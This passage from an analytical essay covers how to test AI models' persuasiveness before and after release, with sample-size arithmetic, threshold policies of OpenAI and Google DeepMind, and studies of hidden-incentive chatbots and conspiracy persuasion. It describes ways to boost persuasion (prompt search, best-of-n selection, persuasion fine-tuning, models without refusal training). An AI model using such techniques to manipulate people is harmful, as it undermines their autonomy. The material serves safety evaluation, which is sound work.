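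Such wide margins and vague definitions weaken the case for thresholds, and OpenAI's alternative, rules on use and monitoring, has advantages. The same ability can help a charity raise money honestly or help a fraudster, so how people use a model matters more than its score. Rules on use can forbid the fraud and allow the fundraising. Monitoring covers what people do with the model, including on subjects no experiment could ethically test, and it doesn't require anyone to forecast an effect from a few hundred volunteers.

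Harm from persuasion may also develop slowly enough for society to respond. In its framework, Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for models that reach the manipulation level, because it expects harm to spread more slowly than in some other scenarios and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes OpenAI's concerns about persuasion as "mundane and reversible" but argues that the threat won't stay that way. A sufficiently persuasive model might even convince other AI systems. If that is right, a company that waits for evidence of misuse could act too late to prevent the damage. No experiment so far has shown a model with anything like that power, but a threshold is meant to identify such a model before it is released to the public.

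A more basic weakness of monitoring is that a company sees conversations but not their effects. It can notice an account sending thousands of political messages, but without a control group it can't tell whether they changed anyone's mind. It also can't monitor people who run downloaded models on their own computers. In the British experiments, choosing the best of 12 replies made a small open model about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's, and OpenAI's terms of service wouldn't cover someone who did this entirely with open models.

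Changes that customers make to a model cause problems for both approaches. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Such tests matter for persuasion because, in one experiment, training a model on persuasive data increased its effect on attitudes by 73%. With the same increase, a model that passed at 8 points could reach almost 14 after fine-tuning.

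Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader problem for society and regulators. But regulators would also need to know how persuasive the models are. A company that drops its threshold could still measure this in human experiments and publish the results.

In practice, the two approaches overlap. Google DeepMind's threshold leads to monitoring, user checks and other safeguards, and OpenAI would use much the same tools without a threshold. The main difference is that a company with a threshold must look for the problem before release and strengthen those safeguards if it finds the problem. That obligation seems worth keeping even if the number is partly arbitrary, as long as the evidence comes from people and the company publishes the number.

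Google DeepMind's obligation may be weaker if other companies offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, because it can take this into account when deciding whether the remaining risk from a dangerous model is acceptable. This is reasonable for a single company, because withholding its model would prevent little harm. But leading models are often within a few points of one another in persuasiveness, so every company could use the others as an excuse to release its own.

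Limits on deployment can reduce the need for an exact forecast. When researchers restricted an AI to the message length and writing speed of human debaters, its effect fell by 4.2 points. The same reduction would lower a model's effect from 12.9 points to 8.7, which is low enough to pass in the margin table when the evidence is a human experiment on a different topic. The limit would annoy people who want long answers quickly, so a company might apply it only to accounts that send political messages to large numbers of people.

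## How should persuasion be tested before a model is released?

A developer can often guess how persuasive its new model is to within two or three percentage points from the results of similar models. But it can't tell in advance which of the model's messages will work best, and it may not notice that a change in post-training has made the model more persuasive. It should therefore test the model on people, and use forecasts mainly to decide what to test.

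The core of a pre-release persuasion test is a randomised trial with a control group. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders, they also didn't tell participants whether they were talking with a person or a machine, so participants' feelings about AI were less likely to affect the comparison.

A trial also has to keep track of everyone who drops out. If a pushy chatbot drives away the people who disagree with it, those who remain will seem more persuaded than they were. Hewitt and colleagues had this problem with campaign adverts, because the testing company usually kept no record of people who left before giving their opinion. Engineers could recover the records for 22 of the surveys. About 4% of people had left after seeing a video, and in only one survey did the choice of video significantly affect whether people finished. A ten-minute conversation gives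 people more time to leave, so a developer can't assume that dropout will affect a chatbot trial as little.

### How many people does a trial need?

If people's final ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups' average ratings is 30 × √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of people in each group. Getting the standard error down to 1 point requires 1,800 people per group.

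Asking for everyone's opinion beforehand makes the trial much cheaper. If the first rating correlates with the final one at 0.8, it accounts for 64% of the variance, and the standard deviation of what remains is

30 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 18.

A standard error of 1 point now takes about 650 people per group. One extra question saves almost two thirds of the participants.

That is precise enough to measure an effect of 10 points, but not to tell two similar models apart. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points requires a standard error of about 0.71, which takes about 1,270 people per group. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes four times as many.

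These figures cover only the error from sampling people. The choice of issues adds more error, because a model that is persuasive on housing may do badly on immigration. In the experiment with 24 models, effects varied between issues with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The table shows how far a model's measured average is likely to be from its true average over all such issues, with 650 people per group in every row.

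| Issues in the trial | Standard error (pp) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1.1 |

Spreading the same people over ten issues instead of one halves the error and adds almost nothing to the cost of the trial. Testing more messages also reduces the error. If the true effects of a model's texts have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial of five texts adds an error of 0.9 points, and a trial of fifty adds 0.3. Trials of conversations don't have this problem, since every participant has a different conversation.

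A developer can reasonably average results within a subject such as politics, but should report politics, health and money separately, because a model could be harmless on two of them and dangerous on the third. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing in the high-risk areas where people are likely to use the model. Zaman and colleagues found that manipulation in one situation hardly predicts manipulation in another, which also supports separate reporting.

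Each topic needs its own groups of participants. A trial with three groups of 1,270 people, one each for the new model, the previous model and a control, takes 3,810 people per topic, or 11,430 for three topics. At $5 a person, that is about $57,000. Long conversations may cost more, but this is still very little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

### Testing the model at its strongest

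People who want to misuse a model will try many ways of making it more persuasive, so the developer should too. One change of instructions shifted GPT-5's persuasive effect by 9 points, and choosing the best of 12 replies added 2 or 3 points to the effect of the Llama models. The developer should therefore test several sets of instructions and use a trained predictor to choose among replies. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer should also test a version fine-tuned for persuasion.

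A developer that tries many sets of instructions can easily overestimate the best one. Suppose eight sets all have a true effect of 10 points, and the developer measures each with a standard error of 1 point. The highest of the eight results will average 11.4. If the developer tested an equally persuasive previous model with only one set of instructions, the new model will seem 1.4 points more persuasive on average. The developer can avoid this error by choosing the instructions in a pilot and then measuring their effect on new people.

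Developers should report refusals separately, since a model can score low because it often refused. If a model refuses in 40% of conversations and its overall effect is 6 points, its effect in the other conversations is 6/0.6, or 10 points, assuming that refusals have no effect. Developers shouldn't simply discard the conversations with refusals, because a model may refuse more often with people who sound upset or vulnerable, and the remaining participants would then no longer be comparable to the control group. A better approach is to test a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, which also shows how persuasive the model could be if someone got around its safeguards.

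### What is a test worth?

A campaign choosing among messages gains more from a modest experiment than from a weak forecaster. Suppose it has ten messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the scores correlate with the true effects at *r*, the top-scoring message beats an average message by 1.54 × *r* points on average. An experiment with a reliability of 0.5 correlates with the true effects at √0.5, or 0.71, so choosing by its results gains 1.1 points. Choosing by a forecaster with a correlation of 0.2 gains 0.3 points.

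The winning message will look better than it is, because the message that comes first in a noisy test is usually both good and lucky. Its measured lead over the average message will be about 2.2 points. To estimate its true lead, the campaign should multiply the measured lead by the reliability. If the average message moves people by 6 points and the winner seems to move them by 8.2, the best estimate for the winner is 7.1.

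With a residual standard deviation of 18 points, this experiment needs about 324 readers per message, or 3,240 in total. Ranking the messages doesn't require a control group. The campaign could also divide the same readers among more or fewer messages.

| Messages tested | Readers per message | Reliability | Gain over an average message (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,620 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 648 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
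| 10 | 324 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 162 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 81 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

A campaign that tests only two messages misses most of the potential gain from testing, however accurately it measures them. Beyond about ten messages, the benefit of having more to choose from is roughly cancelled out because each one is measured less accurately.

Hewitt and colleagues estimated the returns on testing adverts for a typical US Senate campaign. They assumed that an advert costs $15,000 to make, that a test costs $2.50 per participant and that advertising without tests wins one vote per $200. If the standard deviation of adverts' effects is about half their average, as in the archive they analysed, a campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million would then gain 1,581 votes on top of the 5,000 it would have won without testing, and one with $5 million would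 gain 15,197 on top of 25,000. Testing therefore helps rich campaigns more, even in proportion to their budgets, because they can afford to test more adverts and show the best one to more people.

The calculation assumes that if one advert is 50% more persuasive than another in a survey, it is also 50% more persuasive on television. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption. With AI, each version of a message costs almost nothing to make, which should make testing more worthwhile. But drafts by one model may be very similar, and when Hewitt and colleagues assumed almost no variation between adverts, the best policy was to spend nothing on tests.

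### Letting a model choose what to test

A weak forecaster is much more useful for choosing which messages to test than for replacing the test. Suppose a language model writes 100 drafts and a forecaster with a correlation of 0.2 picks the ten it rates highest. Those ten will be about 0.35 points better than average. Testing them on 3,240 people and choosing the winner adds almost 1.1 points, for a total gain of 1.4. Without the forecaster, a campaign would need to test ten drafts on about five times as many people to gain as much.

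If the forecaster is useless, the campaign loses almost nothing, because it still tests ten ordinary drafts. The danger is a forecaster that ranks worse messages higher, for instance because it gives new ideas low scores. A simple safeguard is to test five of its top-ranked drafts alongside five drawn at random. Over several trials, the difference between the two sets would show whether the screening helps.

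In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this approach "simulate-then-validate". They suggest that researchers could also run a planned study on simulated people first, to find instructions that participants might misunderstand. But they argue that simulated results can't confirm an effect, because a model that succeeded in earlier studies may still make systematic errors in the next one.

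False positives are a particular problem. Hullman and colleagues report that in Cui and colleagues' simulated replications, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant with people. If both figures held for the same model, a significant simulated effect would be no evidence that the real effect was significant. A developer should therefore use simulations to rank candidates for a trial, never to decide that a message works.

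### Can predictions replace some of the participants?

Predictions can also make a trial more precise. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes a method that uses real participants to correct the model's errors. Suppose a model predicts an average rating of 62 for 10,000 simulated people who read a message. For the 650 real readers, it predicts an average of 61, but they actually give an average of 56. The model's prediction is 5 points too high, so the researcher lowers the estimate from 62 to 57. The researcher makes the same kind of correction in the control group, then subtracts the control group's estimate from the message group's to find the message's effect.

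The correction removes bias however wrong the model is, as long as the real and simulated people represent the same population and the model hasn't seen the real answers. Whether it also makes the estimate more precise depends on how well the model predicts which individuals in a group will give high or low ratings. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 with the effects of survey experiments doesn't measure this, and a model could predict those effects well but individual ratings poorly.

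*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows when predictions help. A researcher can apply the correction in full, or enter the prediction into a regression, which gives it less weight when it is less accurate. The table shows the variance of each estimate divided by the variance without predictions, so 1 means no change and lower is better. It assumes that predictions and answers have the same variance.

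| Correlation between predictions and answers | Full correction | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The full correction makes the estimate worse when predictions correlate with answers at less than 0.5. Regression avoids this and adds only a tiny bias in small samples, so there is little reason to use anything else.

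The gains in precision have been small in practice. Arbour and colleagues reanalysed two experiments, each with 600 people, on whether more people choose organ donation or green energy when it is the default option. GPT-5.4 predicted each person's choice from their answers to about 500 earlier questions. The predictions had a correlation with the real choices of only 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy, and using regression to adjust for them reduced the variance of the estimated effects by 2% and 14%. When the researchers instead used uncorrected predictions to fill in what each person would have done in the other group, they estimated effects of −28 percentage points for organ donation and −20 for green energy. The experiments had found effects of +4 and +25.

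A language model's predictions help a persuasion trial even less if the trial already asks for people's opinions beforehand. The first rating explains most of the variation in later ratings, so the prediction can help only with the rest. If it correlates with the remaining variation at 0.3, the trial needs 590 people per group instead of 650. In a test on an online platform, Arbour and colleagues found that adjusting for users' past behaviour cut the variance by 15.5%, and adding a language model's prediction increased the reduction only to 16.4%. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) reports that predictions can improve on ordinary adjustment, but its evidence comes from simulations based on a real trial.

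The guide to van Loon and Kanopka's software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), gives a more optimistic example. Spending $5,000 on 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones gives a standard error 28% smaller than spending it all on 1,000 people. However, the example uses invented data in which predictions correlate with answers at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, far above what GPT-5.4 achieved. The guide sensibly recommends measuring the correlation in a pilot first. A pilot of 100 people would have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so it could identify an excellent predictor but not distinguish a poor one from a mediocre one.

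### What researchers can't ethically test

No trial can measure how well a model talks people into suicide or terrorism, but researchers can use tests that are closer to real harm than ordinary policy questions are. For example, they can make participants believe the stakes are real without anyone losing anything. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, food supplements and charities in their studies, and stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. Participants thought they were risking part of a bonus. Afterwards, they watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz on it.

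Testers can also study mild versions of a harm. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied chatbots with hidden incentives, which the researchers revealed only at the end. They excluded illegal and extreme subjects such as self-harm, and designed the conversations to resemble everyday requests.

Researchers have also directly tested persuasion toward false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), chatbots argued for conspiracy theories. The consent form warned people that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone whose chatbot had promoted a conspiracy received a structured correction before leaving.

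These protections are necessary, but they change what the trial measures. People who have just read a warning about inaccurate information may be more sceptical than ordinary users, so the trial could underestimate the danger. The correction prevents the developer from finding out how long the false belief would have lasted. A developer can measure lasting effects for harmless topics and immediate effects for somewhat harmful ones, but has to guess the lasting effects for harmful ones.

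### How long does the effect last?

On harmless subjects, a developer can survey people again later to see whether the effect lasts. In the British experiments of 2025, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If a new model shifted opinions by 10 points and its effect faded at a similar rate, 4 points would remain after a month, which a follow-up survey with about 320 people per group could detect.

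Comparing how long two models' effects last is much harder. If one model is 2 points more persuasive at first, and 40% of each model's effect remains after a month, the difference is then 0.8 points. Detecting it takes nearly 8,000 people per group who return for the follow-up. A developer can reasonably run a follow-up for its most persuasive model and skip the comparison, unless it has reason to think one model's effects fade more slowly. Hewitt and colleagues point out that some adverts may have effects that are smaller at first but last longer, and that researchers know very little about this.

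### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Most people use chatbots for help or information, and nobody has told the model to persuade them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated such conversations with five models, with users asking about mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge. They used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. Gemini detected at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit.

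The figure is less alarming than it sounds because the techniques include logical arguments, evidence and encouragement. A reply that gives a reason for its advice counts as persuasion, so a helpful model could hardly avoid it. The study didn't measure whether anyone's views changed. Because almost every reply contains persuasive techniques, a developer can't use their mere presence as a warning sign.

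A trial can measure a model's unprompted influence by including a group that talks with the model when it hasn't been told to persuade. *DeliberationBench* did this with 4,088 Americans, six models and 65 policy proposals. Conversations about the proposals shifted people's views, though less than when models are told to persuade.

When a model isn't assigned a position to argue for, it's unclear which direction counts as persuasion. If the model flatters everyone, support for a policy may rise by 5 points among supporters and fall by 5 among opponents, for an average effect of zero. The trial should therefore also measure whether opinions spread further apart. In *DeliberationBench*, they spread slightly, but the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant.

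The study also suggests a way to judge whether an influence is healthy. It compared the shifts with those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it and questions experts. People who talked with the models tended to shift in the same direction as people in the polls. That is mildly reassuring, though a model could move people in that direction for bad reasons.

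The researchers found no significant differences between the six models, but the comparison was imprecise. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the estimated difference between two models on one topic had a standard error of roughly 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. A developer couldn't conclude from this result that its next model would be as harmless as the others.

### Testing after release

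A company can't learn from monitoring conversations what users would have thought without the model, so it has to keep running experiments after release. For example, it could ask for volunteers among its users, randomly assign them to the ordinary model or to one told to present both sides, and compare their opinions a month later. Unlike the paid participants in most trials, these volunteers would already use the chatbot and perhaps trust it.

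The developer should also repeat the original trial at regular intervals, and whenever it changes the post-training or adds a feature such as voice or long-term memory. Akbulut and colleagues tested only text, so their results may not hold for a model that speaks. Every repeat should include the same older model, unchanged. If both models' effects rise by 3 points, the cause is probably a change in the audience or the issues rather than in the new model.

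Some standards of comparison will go out of date. *DeliberationBench* left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last deliberative poll on it. Automatic counts of manipulative tactics need checking. Akbulut and colleagues checked their automated judge against 499 human-labelled replies, and used it only on conversations about public policy because they had not validated it on the other subjects.

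### Recording forecasts before each trial

Before each trial, the developer should record predictions of the new model's effect. Staff, a language model and a simple rule, such as the average effect of other leading models, could each supply an estimate and a range that should contain the effect 80% of the time. This takes almost no effort, and comparing the predictions with the trial results is the only way to find out whether a forecast could safely replace a trial.

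A forecaster's record takes time to become useful. After 25 trials, a well-calibrated forecaster's ranges should contain about 20 of the results, and 15 or fewer would be good evidence of overconfidence. The forecaster's errors should also be smaller than those of the simple rule, which was typically off by about 2 points.

Testing forecasts about single messages takes even more data. In an experiment with a reliability of 0.5, a forecaster with a true correlation of 0.2 will have a measured correlation of about 0.14. Fifty messages are too few to distinguish that from zero, but 500 are enough. A developer that tests 50 messages in each trial would have enough data after ten trials, provided it kept every forecast, including the inaccurate ones.
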